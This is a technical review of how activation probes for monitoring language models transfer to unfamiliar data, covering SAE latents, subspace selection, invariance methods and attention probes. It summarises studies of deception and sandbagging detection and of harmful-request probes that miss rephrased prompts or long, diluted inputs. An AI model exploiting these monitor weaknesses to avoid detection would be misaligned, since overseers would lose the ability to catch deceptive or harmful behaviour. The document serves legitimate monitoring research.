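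Selecting neurons by their descriptions may help a detector transfer, because a detector built without labelled examples can't learn spurious correlations from them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used an AI agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons by the text that activates them and by their effect on the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labels. The detector's accuracy is limited by the descriptions, which may not be precise enough to tell a harmful request from an innocent one on the same subject. That is much harder than the task Tigges and colleagues tested, in which a language model given a neuron's description could tell text that activates the neuron from random text 95 per cent of the time.

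Training on labels with an L1 penalty again makes the choice of neurons arbitrary, so a readable list of neurons can mislead readers about where the model stores a concept. In the hallucination experiments by Cavus and colleagues, a probe's performance on its training dataset also predicted transfer poorly. The probe for biomedical questions had the highest AUROC on its own dataset, 0.97, but transferred worst. The probe for trivia questions scored 0.81 on its own dataset and 0.87 on the biomedical one. These two probes shared four neurons, but no neuron appeared in the probes for all three datasets.

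### Comparisons from 2026

Newer studies of SAE probes mostly agree with the results from 2025. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared SAE latents with dense activations from one layer of Gemma-2-27B for detecting deception. On most datasets, the SAE latents scored about the same or slightly lower. The main exception was a setting that combined deception with pressure to cause harm, where SAE latents improved some individual probes and seemed to help separate deception from other safety-related signals.

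The evidence from vision-language models, which take both images and text, is more mixed. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) tried to detect images that an attacker had altered to mislead the model. On medical images from the training source, the SAE detector did slightly worse than a dense one. The paper attributes this to the greater capacity of dense activations to fit, and overfit, familiar data. When training and test images came from different domains, the baseline methods performed poorly. So the original hypothesis may hold for some kinds of attack, even though it failed for harmful requests.

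SAE latents clearly helped in a task without labels for the concept. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) trained detectors only on safe inputs and had them flag anything unusual. On models with at least 8 billion parameters, replacing dense activations with SAE latents raised one detector's mean AUROC from 0.69 to 0.81. Without labels to learn a direction from, SAE features are a better starting point than raw coordinates. A developer with labelled examples of both classes can train a dense probe to find the direction, so this advantage may not apply.

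Few comparisons show whether the choice of latents matters. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes a useful control, a probe on 20 randomly chosen active latents. If random latents did nearly as well as selected ones, the signal would have to be spread across many latents, and the descriptions of the selected latents would explain little about why the probe works.

### Finding spurious cues before training

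SAEs have been more useful for inspecting the training data than for replacing the dense probe. The procedure is to rank latents by how much their mean activation differs between the classes, read the descriptions of the top ones, and look for any unrelated to the concept.

In a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT, Kantamneni and colleagues found one latent that separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. In another task, recognising headlines from Barack Obama's presidency, the best latent responded to strings of numbers and had an AUROC of 0.78.

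The same method exposed wrong labels in CoLA, a standard collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A latent that seemed to respond to bad grammar often differed from the labels, and many of the sentences where it differed really were ungrammatical. The majority vote of three language models differed from 25 per cent of the labels in a sample of 1,000. On those examples, the single latent was more accurate than a probe with 128 latents, which was much more accurate than dense logistic regression. A probe with few free weights can't adapt much to systematic errors in its labels. However, all three were about equally accurate on the full set of corrected labels, so the single latent must have done worse on the sentences whose original labels were right.

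The descriptions of latents also need checking, because a misleading description could cause a developer to discard a relevant latent or overlook a spurious one. In the same study, a latent that identified text about Italy was described as responding to the names of researchers. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites earlier findings that such descriptions can fit new texts poorly. In its own tests, the descriptions worked better on chat conversations, which resembled the SAE's training data.

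Developers can find many of the same cues without an SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues ran their dense probe for detecting AI-written text on 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation. This method reveals the probe's strongest cue but may miss the second or third, whereas an SAE lists many cues separately. Looking up existing descriptions of latents was also easier than searching through text.

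A spurious cue is a property of the dataset, so the SAE doesn't have to come from the model the developer wants to monitor. Smith and colleagues suggest searching for cues with a smaller open model that already has SAEs, such as Gemma 2. The developer can then correct the data and train a dense probe on the larger model.

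## Does restricting a probe to a chosen subspace improve transfer?

A developer can also restrict a probe without using an SAE, by projecting activations onto a few directions before training. Principal components, the perpendicular directions of greatest variance, are a natural choice because finding them requires no labels. A probe on 15 components has only 15 weights and can't respond to anything along the other directions, so its transfer depends on which 15 the developer chooses.

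### Deception probes trained on role-play

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes on role-play scenarios that gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a chance to lie, then tested them on three other datasets. In the first, the model acts as a trader and decides whether to report its use of insider information. In the second, it has already hidden that use and is asked to confirm that it used none. In the third, called sandbagging, the model is instructed to underperform deliberately on some tasks.

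GPT-4o labelled the responses, and the researchers dropped the ambiguous ones, leaving only 59 honest and 172 deceptive examples for training. They averaged the layer 15 activations over each response, rescaled the coordinates to have equal variance, and computed the first 100 principal components of the role-play data.

A logistic regression probe trained on the full role-play activations had an AUROC of 0.706 on the insider trading reports, 0.874 on the confirmations and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes restricted to the 100 role-play components but trained on labelled examples from each test dataset scored 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869. Those components therefore hold enough information to detect deception in all three datasets, but the role-play probe learned a direction that transfers poorly to two of them.

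Yoo and Skapars used a greedy search to look for a better subset. Starting with no components, the search tries adding each remaining component at each step, trains a probe on the role-play data with the enlarged set, and keeps the component that most improves the AUROC on the target dataset. It stops when no addition raises the AUROC by more than 0.001. They ran the search on four fifths of the target data and tested the result on the remaining fifth, rotating through all five parts.

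The search chose 15 components on average for the reports, 8 for the confirmations and 14 for sandbagging. On the two harder datasets, the resulting probes came close to those trained on the target:

| Training data and space | Insider trading reports | Sandbagging |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Role-play, full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Role-play, 19 components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
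| Role-play, components chosen by greedy search | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Target data, all 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

Yoo and Skapars treat the greedy result as an upper bound, because the search uses target labels that a developer facing a new domain wouldn't have. (It isn't a strict bound, since a greedy search can miss the best subset.)

### How much the target labels contribute

The target labels may contribute more to the result than the table suggests. The probe's weights come from the role-play data, but the search can use the target labels to discard any component whose weight has the wrong sign for the target.

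Suppose 30 components each separate the target's classes by half a standard deviation, with independent noise, and the role-play weights on them are equally large but have random signs. About 15 weights will have the right sign by luck. A probe that uses all 30 components performs at chance, while a search that keeps only the 15 with the right sign reaches an AUROC of 0.91, even though the role-play data contain no information about the target. Testing on held-out target examples wouldn't reveal the problem, because those signs are right for the held-out examples too.

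If the search had found components for deception in general, it should have chosen many of the same ones for different targets. When it was run once on each of the three full target datasets, it chose only five components for more than one target, and none for all three. Random sets of the same sizes would share about four. So there is good evidence that each target has a transferable subset, but little evidence that the targets share one.

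### Why simple rankings fail

For a probe on selected components, the gap between the average scores of the two target classes is

gap = Σ w_j δ_j,

where w_j is the weight learned from the source data and δ_j is the difference between the target's class means along component j. A component widens the gap only if w_j and δ_j have the same sign. Three simple rankings leave out part of this condition.

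Ranking components by variance uses neither quantity. With the same number of components, it matched the greedy search only on the confirmations, where the full probe already did well.

Ranking components by the size of the source probe's weights ignores δ_j, and probes built from this ranking transferred about as well as the full probe. Of the 15 components the source probe relied on most, 8 were among the 10 with the highest variance, compared with only 3 of the 35 components the greedy search selected.

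Ranking components by the weights of a target-trained probe finds those that matter in the target domain, but does not account for the sign of w_j. The ranking worked well on the reports but less well than the greedy search on the confirmations. On sandbagging, the AUROC was below 0.5, which would be expected if many of the most useful components had role-play weights with the wrong sign.

### Letting a language model choose

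Yoo and Skapars then tried to choose components without target data. For each of the 100 components, they gave GPT-5-mini the eight role-play examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. They had the model describe how the two groups differed and rate from 1 to 10 how useful that difference would be for detecting deception in other domains, with low scores for surface cues and task-specific phrasing. No component scored above 6, and the researchers kept the 19 that scored 6 in two separate runs.

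One of these contrasted denying or deflecting with giving details. A probe on the 19 components closed 78 per cent of the gap between the full probe and the greedy search on the insider trading reports, and 25 per cent on sandbagging. On both, it did much better than a probe on the 19 highest-variance components. It also did better than a probe on the other 81 components on all three datasets. On the confirmations, it did about as well as the other methods.

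The controls suggest that the model's choice of components matters. However, the highest-variance components are a weak comparison, because the source probe that transferred poorly relied heavily on them. Random sets of 19 components would be a fairer comparison. The sandbagging gain is also small. With 621 test examples, an AUROC of 0.66 has a margin of error of about ±0.04. The gain of 0.175 on the reports is well outside the margin of error for that dataset.

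The ratings were noisy, and some useful components received low scores. The greedy search chose one component for both reports and sandbagging, but it scored only 3 because GPT-5-mini described it as a contrast between medical and project vocabulary. The descriptions were based on 16 examples per component, and Yoo and Skapars did not test them by changing the components while the model was running. All the results come from one layer of one model and one small source dataset.

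### What other ways of choosing the space require

Other methods also restrict or reshape the space before or during training. They differ in their assumptions and in the information they need about the target domain.

| Method | Needed about the target domain | Main assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy search | Labelled examples | Enough source weights have the right sign |
| Selection by a language model | Nothing | Descriptions reveal which contrasts are general |
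| A few directions chosen with source labels | Nothing | The main differences between the source classes persist |
| Whitening, which gives all directions equal variance | Nothing | Misleading features have high variance |
| Removing nuisance directions | Which nuisances will change | Available examples isolate those nuisances |
| Penalising differences between training domains | Nothing, but training needs several labelled domains | The target differs from them as they differ from each other |
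| Centroids instead of activations | Nothing | The network itself makes little use of misleading features |

### Using variance and source labels

Keeping only the highest-variance components sometimes changes little. When Yao and colleagues reduced activations to 64 components, the AUROC of their difference-of-means probes for rhetorical questions stayed almost the same. *HalluWord* (2026) found a modest effect when transferring a hallucination probe from one vision-language model to others. Using 512 components instead of 128 slightly improved detection on the source model but lowered the mean F1 score on the other models from 49.4 to 47.0 per cent.

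Source labels can guide the choice of subspace. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used partial least squares, which finds the directions that covary most with the label. For two classes, the first direction is the difference of class means. Adding directions moves the probe towards the linear discriminant analysis solution, so the number of directions controls how much the probe corrects for nuisances.

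Probes for whether an answer was correct worked best with two to eight directions. On GPT-2, the AUROC fell from 0.76 with three directions to 0.62 with 32. But these tests used the same dataset for training and testing. When Cho and colleagues trained probes on a single dataset and tested them on others, the AUROCs were near chance, from 0.39 to 0.66. Training on several datasets raised the AUROCs to between 0.73 and 0.91 on instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters.

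Whitening keeps all the directions but rescales them. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show that the L2 penalty, which favours coordinates with large values, also favours directions with high variance. If direction k has variance λ_k and contributes v_k standard deviations to the score, the penalty is proportional to

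Σ v_k² / λ_k.

Whitening sets every λ_k to 1 and removes this preference.

On Waterbirds, a dataset of bird pictures in which the background usually predicts the type of bird, whitening raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background by 13.5 percentage points. It made no significant difference on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which negation words are the misleading cue. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may not be a high-variance feature and may sometimes be needed for the task. Whitening also requires estimating the covariance matrix, which is unreliable with few examples. Holstege and colleagues reduced this problem by adjusting the estimated variances.

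### Removing known nuisances

A developer who knows which nuisance feature will change can remove its direction before training. INLP and LEACE can do this if the training examples are labelled for that feature, but they can also remove the concept. If all harmful prompts are instructions and all harmless ones are questions, sentence type and harm have the same difference of means, so LEACE would erase both.

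Using pairs of inputs that differ only in the nuisance avoids this. In *GRIT*, Bai, Currie and colleagues (2025) subtract one input's activations from the other's in each pair, find the r directions along which these differences are largest, and project those directions out of all the activations. They then train an ordinary probe on what remains. For the harmful prompts, each pair could be the same request written as a question and as an instruction, and the pairs wouldn't need labels for harm.

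In the earlier two-dimensional example, the concept lies along (1, 0) and the nuisance along (0.6, 0.8). Projecting out the nuisance leaves the direction (0.8, −0.6), which keeps 80 per cent of the distance between the class means. The probe is then 94.5 per cent accurate however strong the nuisance is, even if its correlation with the label reverses. But if a new nuisance along (0.6, −0.8) replaces it, accuracy drops to 70 per cent.

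Bai and colleagues tested the method on activations from the image model CLIP. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 52.7 to 70.1 per cent with 240 pairs of images, each showing the same bird on land and water backgrounds. A test on pictures of cars shows that the pairs have to cover every important nuisance. In training, both the background and a nearby object predicted the type of car, and the researchers had 256 pairs to divide between the two.

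| Pairs used | Worst-group accuracy | Accuracy when only the object cue changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20.4% | 76.0% |
| Background only | 56.7% | 68.4% |
| Object only | 43.8% | 94.1% |
| Half of each | 71.9% | 85.1% |

Removing only the background made the probe more vulnerable to a change of object, probably because it then relied more on the object. The same could happen with text if a developer removed one formatting cue and left another. These experiments used images, and it may be harder to write pairs of prompts that differ in style but have exactly the same intent.

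### Penalising differences between training domains

Invariance methods compare several training domains to identify unreliable cues. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) adds a penalty if multiplying all the probe's scores by a constant would improve the fit in any one domain. V-REx penalises the variance of the loss across domains, and GroupDRO gives more weight to domains with a higher loss.

Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, tested these methods on language model activations. For one task, they trained probes to detect harmful requests, treating plain requests and those disguised by role-play or similar framing as two domains. In training, 95 per cent of the harmful requests were disguised and 95 per cent of the harmless ones were plain. The test data kept this relationship, removed it or reversed it. Accuracies on Gemma-2B were:

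| Probe | Same as training | No relationship | Reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 94.5% | 70.8% | 46.5% |
| IRM | 94.3% | 71.4% | 47.5% |
| V-REx | 94.5% | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| GroupDRO | 94.3% | 71.1% | 47.1% |
| CARE, shared direction | 91.0% | 86.8% | 81.5% |

The three invariance methods improved on logistic regression by at most one percentage point. One likely reason is that the training set had fewer examples than the activations have coordinates. A probe can then fit every domain almost perfectly, leaving hardly any loss for the methods to compare. According to *Against All Likelihood* (2026), there is also limited evidence that IRM beats ordinary training. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, IRM raised accuracy from 17.0 to 59.9 per cent on coloured digits, a standard test for such methods, but lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 52.7 to 47.8 per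 cent.

Karlekar and colleagues propose CARE, a method that learns one direction shared by all domains and, for each domain, a further direction perpendicular to the shared one. A monitor can use the shared direction alone when an input's domain is unknown. On a separate collection of harmful and harmless prompts, the shared direction was 79.7 per cent accurate, compared with 65.7 per cent for logistic regression.

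CARE probably does not work by comparing domains. In a task about singular and plural subjects, Karlekar and colleagues randomly flipped up to half of the domain labels in the training data. When half are flipped, the labels contain no information about the domain. Yet on reversed test data with Ministral-3B, the shared direction remained at least 72 per cent accurate, compared with 78 per cent with correct labels. Logistic regression scored only 7 per cent on a test of this kind. Most of the improvement must therefore come from another part of the method, perhaps from fixing the length of each direction or from fitting several directions jointly. Applying the same constraints to an ordinary probe would help identify the cause.

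### Probing centroids instead of activations

Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, propose replacing activations with vectors that describe what part of the network does to them. If f is that part, such as one layer's neurons and their output weights, and J is the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs, the centroid at an input is

μ = Jᵀ1,

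where 1 is a vector of ones. Each coordinate of the centroid measures how much the sum of all the outputs would change if the corresponding input rose slightly. In a single layer of neurons that output zero below a threshold, the centroid is the sum of the input weights of the active neurons. Two inputs that activate the same neurons have the same centroid, even if their activations are far apart.

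A probe on centroids is meant to ignore information that the network carries but doesn't use. Walker and colleagues tested this by training networks to classify pictures of clothing with added colours. When colour was unrelated to the type of clothing, a probe could still read it from the activations, but much less well from the centroids. Using centroids would probably not stop a probe from relying on question marks, because distinguishing questions from instructions helps a language model respond appropriately.

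The evidence on language models is weaker. Walker and colleagues computed difference-of-means probes on Llama-3.1-8B from likely and unlikely text, then tested them on Marks and Tegmark's true and false statements. The centroid probes generalised better than the activation probes, which they take as evidence that centroids capture the act of producing a truthful statement. But the training data had no truth labels, and likely text is often true, so the centroid probes may only have been better at detecting plausibility. Training both kinds of probe on true and false statements about one topic, then testing them on another, would compare them more directly.

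Extracting centroids took only 10 to 15 per cent longer than extracting activations and needs no target data. However, the definition of a centroid sums the outputs with equal weight on each coordinate, which is an arbitrary choice. Reversing the sign of one output coordinate would produce different centroids and possibly a different probe, even if later layers compensated so that the model's final output stayed the same.

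## Do broader training data and larger probes improve transfer?

Restricting a probe compensates for gaps in its training data. A developer can also collect more varied data, or train a larger probe that can express more complicated rules than a single weighted sum. More varied data usually improve transfer. Larger probes improve it in some experiments and worsen it in others, largely depending on how varied the data are.

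### What probes learn from two collections of prompts

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to detect malicious prompts in seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set combined harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset with harmful prompts from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. Accuracy was above 98 per cent on held-out prompts from the same datasets, but the probes detected between 0 and 43 per cent of harmful prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, which were not used in training. Probing larger models did not reliably improve detection.

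These detection rates depend on a fixed threshold, so a general drop in scores could explain some of the misses, but not all of them. In nine of the fourteen combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a smaller share of HarmBench's harmful prompts than of the harmless prompts in Dolly, another unfamiliar collection. This could not happen at any threshold if the probe ranked the harmful prompts above the harmless ones. In the worst case, it flagged none of the harmful prompts and 10 per cent of the harmless ones.

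Sentence type is a likely cause. The harmless training prompts were instructions, while the prompts in ForbiddenQuestions were questions, so a probe could treat a question as a sign of harm. The harmful requests in AdvBench are instructions. Treating questions as a sign of harm would be the reverse of the cue that Smith and colleagues found, where questions were a sign of harmlessness.

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of wording by having GPT-4o replace the dangerous words in harmful prompts with innocent ones while keeping the sentence structure. A question about making a bomb, for example, became one about making bread. Probes trained on the original prompts classified only 8 to 37 per cent of the rewritten ones as harmless. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the rewritten prompts to change their structure, this rose to between 83 and 100 per cent. The probes also responded to single words.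 They wrongly flagged as harmful 40 to 80 per cent of harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process.

The probes relied on structure and vocabulary, but may also have learned something about harm. Wang and colleagues report whether the rewritten prompts crossed the threshold, but not whether they scored lower than the originals. The training data also contained no harmless prompts worded like the harmful ones, so training did not penalise the probes for relying on structure.

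A classifier based on counts of words and short phrases was 84 to 100 per cent accurate on the original sources, so separating the two collections required no understanding of harm. This doesn't prove that the probes used the same cues. Word counts can also be useful on new data. When Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues compared monitors out of distribution on seven tasks, a classifier using weighted word counts scored significantly above chance. Attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token, did too.

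A more flexible classifier did not fix the poor transfer. On one Gemma model, Wang and colleagues tried replacing the support vector machine with either logistic regression or a multilayer perceptron, a small neural network with 100 hidden units. All three classifiers were 99 per cent accurate on the training source but only about 23 to 30 per cent accurate on the rewritten prompts.

When Wang and colleagues asked three of the language models directly whether a prompt was harmful, the models answered correctly at least 96 per cent of the time. The models can therefore make the distinction, although they may do some of the necessary computation only when asked. Smith and colleagues' dense probe for harmful intent ranked unfamiliar prompts almost perfectly, which suggests that activations can contain the information even when the model isn't asked. Their experiment used a different model and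 measured ranking instead of accuracy, but their probe most likely did better because its training data was cleaner and more varied.

### Why more domains help

Training data from a single domain isn't enough to distinguish features that belong to the concept from features that only correlate with it in that domain. Adding a second domain helps if a correlated feature has a different relationship with the label there, because its contributions from the two domains then partly cancel.

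Suppose a core feature has a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 in every domain. Twenty cues each have a ratio of 0.5, but in each domain every cue is equally likely to point towards the label or away from it. We pool equal amounts of data from K domains and use the difference of class means as the probe. The core feature's weight is then 1, while each cue's weight is 0.5 times the average of K random signs, which typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. By the same reasoning as for features that fail together, average accuracy in a new domain is about

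Φ(1 / √(1 + 6.25/K)).

Of the 6.25, 5 comes from the noise the cues add to the score and 1.25 from their unpredictable signs in the new domain.

| Training domains | Accuracy on new examples from those domains | Accuracy in a new domain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 99% | 64% |
| 4 | 92% | 73% |
| 10 | 88% | 78% |
| 40 | 85% | 82% |

A probe that used only the core feature would be 84 per cent accurate in every domain. As domains are added, the trained probe gets worse on familiar data and better on unfamiliar data, so a developer who looks only at in-distribution accuracy would choose the probe that transfers worst. The figures in the table are for unlimited examples from each domain, so more examples from the same domains would not improve transfer.

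### One dataset or forty-one

*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* gives early evidence of this pattern. The researchers first trained probes on TruthfulQA alone, a dataset of questions that often lead people and models to give false answers. Probes using logistic regression were 82 per cent accurate on further TruthfulQA examples but only 54 per cent, on average, on eight other datasets, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Probes using the difference of means fell from 77 to 51 per cent.

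They then trained on 41 datasets covering 14 kinds of task. The same eight test datasets covered three other kinds: sentence completion, short factual questions and summarisation. This is a stricter test than the one for Ying and colleagues' joint truth probe, whose training data included every test domain. On the chat version of LLaMA-2-7B, logistic regression reached 69 per cent and the difference of means reached 70 per cent. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 65 per cent.

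Probes were generally more accurate when their training data covered more kinds of task. The number of examples mattered much less. Training on ten examples from each dataset (about 400 in total) worked about as well as training on 800 from each (about 33,000).

An accuracy of 70 per cent is still modest. Logistic regression reached 79 per cent when the training data also included examples from the test datasets, so even broad training left the probe less accurate on unfamiliar tasks. Some of the improvement may come from a cue that the datasets share. For TriviaQA and several other datasets, GPT-4-turbo wrote the false answers, while the true answers came from the original datasets. A probe could learn to recognise GPT-4-turbo's style and do well on any test dataset built in the same way. Adding more datasets of this kind would not remove the cue, because broader training only cancels cues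 that vary between datasets.

Many developers have to train probes on text from elsewhere because their model rarely produces the behaviour they want to detect. Kirch and colleagues (2026) studied probes trained on text that the monitored model had not produced. They found that a change of domain hurt probe performance more than a change in the strategy used to generate the responses. This suggests that text from another source in the right domain may be more useful for training than the model's own text from the wrong domain.

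### When eight other datasets are not enough

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, found that a probe trained on several datasets can still depend on the differences between them. They collected 6,049 texts by language learners, in seven languages and from nine sources. They trained probes to predict each writer's proficiency on a standard European scale from the activations of seven embedding models, which are language models trained to turn a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.

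The researchers measured performance by weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the human ratings and 0 for agreement no better than chance. When the training and test texts came from the same mixture of all nine sources, the probes' average was 0.587. Training on eight sources and testing on the ninth lowered it by about 35 per cent, to 0.379. A baseline that used only text length, sentence length and word length scored 0.446 in the first test and 0.336 in the second, so the probes' advantage over it shrank from 0.141 to 0.043.

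The source of a text is a strong clue to the writer's level. Of the 806 Italian texts, 775 are rated at one of two adjacent levels in the lower to middle range. In one of the English collections, 373 of 488 texts are in the top levels. A probe that detects the source can therefore predict the level well without using the quality of the writing, which raises its score on the mixed test set. Detecting the source doesn't help when the texts come from a new one.

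Adding a dataset can thus make membership of that dataset a new spurious feature. The remedy is to sample or weight the examples so that each label has the same proportion in every training dataset. Membership then does not help the probe predict the label. This is difficult with the learner texts, because several sources contain hardly any texts by beginners or by advanced writers.

The ratings may also not measure quite the same thing. In some collections three people rated each text, in another a crowd compared pairs of texts, and in yet another the rating reflects the course the learner was taking. If so, even a probe that had learned one collection's standard perfectly would lose accuracy on a collection with a different standard.

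### How a larger probe can use cues that cancel

Adding training domains may not help a nonlinear probe in the same way as a linear one. A linear probe has one weight for each cue, so if a cue correlates positively with the concept in one domain and negatively in another, training on both tends to push its weight towards zero. A nonlinear probe can distinguish the domains and use the cue with the correct sign in each.

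Suppose b is +1 in one training domain and −1 in the other, and a cue always equals the label times b. If the domains are equally large and balanced, the cue has no overall correlation with the label, and a linear probe ignores it. A nonlinear probe can multiply the cue by b and recover the label perfectly. In a third domain, its predictions depend on which training domain the new inputs resemble. A nonlinear probe could likewise keep 99 per cent accuracy on all forty training domains in the earlier table without relying mainly on the core feature.

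Neither linear probes nor MLPs did consistently better in Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan's results. Each probe type could use any of several layers. On the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best MLP for regression scored 0.512 on held-out sources, compared with 0.377 for linear regression. On a smaller model, E5-Large, linear regression scored higher on held-out sources (0.520 against 0.487), but the MLP scored higher on the mixed test set. The 0.520 was the highest held-out score for any probe, while an MLP had the highest score on the mixed test set.

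*From Signals to Transfer* (2026) provides clearer evidence against larger probes. Srey, Wu and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a language model's statements were correct. In one experiment, they trained the probes on claims from biographies generated by Qwen3-8B, using the last layer's activation at the final token. They then tested the probes on further claims from these biographies and on eight other sets of claims about subjects such as cities, films and artworks.

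| Probe | Labelled claims | AUROC on the training source | Mean AUROC on the eight other sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 64 | 0.648 | 0.581 |
| Linear | 128 | 0.724 | 0.608 |
| MLP | 128 | 0.737 | 0.572 |
| Linear | 256 | 0.782 | 0.620 |

With 128 labels, the MLP did slightly better than the linear probe on the source they were trained on but worse on all eight other sets. Its average over those eight sets was 0.036 lower. The uncertainty in each average is about 0.01, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance in the test examples. Quadrupling the number of labels from the same source improved the linear probe by 0.134 on that source but by only 0.039 on the other sets.

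Srey and colleagues also compared linear probes, MLPs and small convolutional networks on seven question-answering datasets. The larger probes did better than linear ones with some weak inputs, such as a single measure of uncertainty, but added little when the input was the activation itself. They generally did worse on unfamiliar datasets.

Reducing the input can help more than enlarging the probe. Srey and colleagues tested one input of only three numbers: two describe how much the activations differ between layers, and the third is the average uncertainty of the model's next-token predictions. On Qwen3-8B, a linear probe using these numbers had an AUROC of 0.746 on unfamiliar kinds of question, compared with 0.640 for one using the average activation. On new datasets with familiar kinds of question, the probe using the average activation did better, with 0.797 against 0.760.

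But a small input doesn't guarantee stable behaviour. When the input was a single measure of how layers differ, probes trained on different datasets sometimes learned opposite signs for it and ranked the same test answers in nearly reverse order. The best input also changed when Srey and colleagues repeated the comparison on a Gemma model.

### Combining evidence across a long input

Larger probes can apply more complex rules than linear ones, and many also combine information from different tokens differently. How they combine it can matter more for transfer than their size. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) compared such designs for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, but the tests also included inputs of up to about a million tokens.

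The simplest probe scores every token with the same linear weights and averages the scores. A 100-token request accounts for a tenth of the tokens in a 1,000-token prompt but only about one in 9,000 in a 900,000-token prompt. In the longer prompt, the request would barely change the average even if the weights were perfect.

An attention probe computes a weighted average instead, and learns which tokens deserve more weight. Kramár and colleagues' version first passes each activation x_j through a small neural network to get a vector y_j. For each of several "heads", it then computes

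score = Σ exp(q·y_j)(v·y_j) / Σ exp(q·y_j),

where the learned vector q determines how much weight a token gets and v determines what it contributes. The final score is the sum over heads.

This reduces dilution but doesn't remove it. Suppose each of the 100 relevant tokens gets e⁵ (about 148) times the weight of an ordinary token. Together they receive 94 per cent of the weight in the 1,000-token prompt, but only 1.6 per cent in the 900,000-token one. A probe that works almost perfectly on short prompts can therefore fail on long ones even if every token's activation looks the same as in training.

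Taking the highest token score avoids dilution, but a longer input has more chances to produce a high score by accident. With independent Gaussian noise, the maximum is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean for 1,000 tokens and 4.8 for 900,000. As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues compute the attention-weighted average within every window of ten neighbouring tokens and take the highest of these averages. This reduces the influence of a single unusual token without letting the rest of a long input dilute the score.

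| Design | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless multi-turn security conversations flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, average over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 75.4% |
| Attention over the whole input | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| Attention within windows, highest average | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
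| Attention, with long inputs in training | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 4.9% |

The first two designs train their linear weights in the same way and differ only in how they combine the token scores during use. Replacing the averaging reduced missed long attacks from 99.1 to 1.7 per cent, so the averaging, not the direction of the weights, caused most of the failure. The change also caused far more false alarms. The attention probe is much more flexible than the linear one but still missed most long attacks. Its extra capacity helped little until the researchers changed how it combined tokens or trained it on long inputs.

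Training on long inputs worked well but cost 22 times as much, because the activations no longer fitted in the accelerators' memory. A better way of combining tokens achieved nearly the same result with short training prompts. This was possible because the researchers knew how the new inputs would differ and could build a probe less sensitive to that difference.

Attacks in multi-turn conversations were harder to detect. The last two designs in the table still missed more than a quarter of them, even though the training data included multi-turn conversations. The malicious purpose in these conversations only becomes clear over several turns, so perhaps no short window contains enough evidence. The training conversations were also synthetic and differed systematically from the test conversations.

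The miss rates depend partly on the choice of threshold. Kramár and colleagues penalised false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, which favours a high threshold. Judging by the percentages, there were only about 61 harmless security conversations, so small differences in the last column mean little. No design was best on every kind of input.

### When extra capacity helps

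Kramár and colleagues' nonlinear probes also depended on the random seed. The researchers trained each design 100 times and kept the version with the lowest error on validation data. Choosing that version over the median one lowered the test error by only 0.008 on average, while switching from the linear probe that averages over tokens to the best design lowered it by 0.039. Some of the versions they rejected would have done much better on the test data, but the researchers could not identify them from the validation scores. This is the same underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues found in deep networks.

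The truthfulness experiments with 41 datasets provide the most direct evidence that the effect of a classifier's capacity depends on the variety of its training data. The researchers fine-tuned the whole language model to classify answers, which gives the classifier far more capacity than a probe. Fine-tuning transferred less well than the probes when the training data covered one kind of task, but with all 14 kinds it reached 78 per cent on new kinds of task, compared with about 70 for the probes.

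A likely explanation is that separate rules for each dataset become harder to learn as the number of datasets grows, while a rule that works for all of them only has to be learned once. If that common rule is more complicated than a weighted sum, a flexible classifier can represent it more accurately than a linear probe can. Training a flexible classifier on only one dataset doesn't favour the common rule over a rule specific to that dataset.

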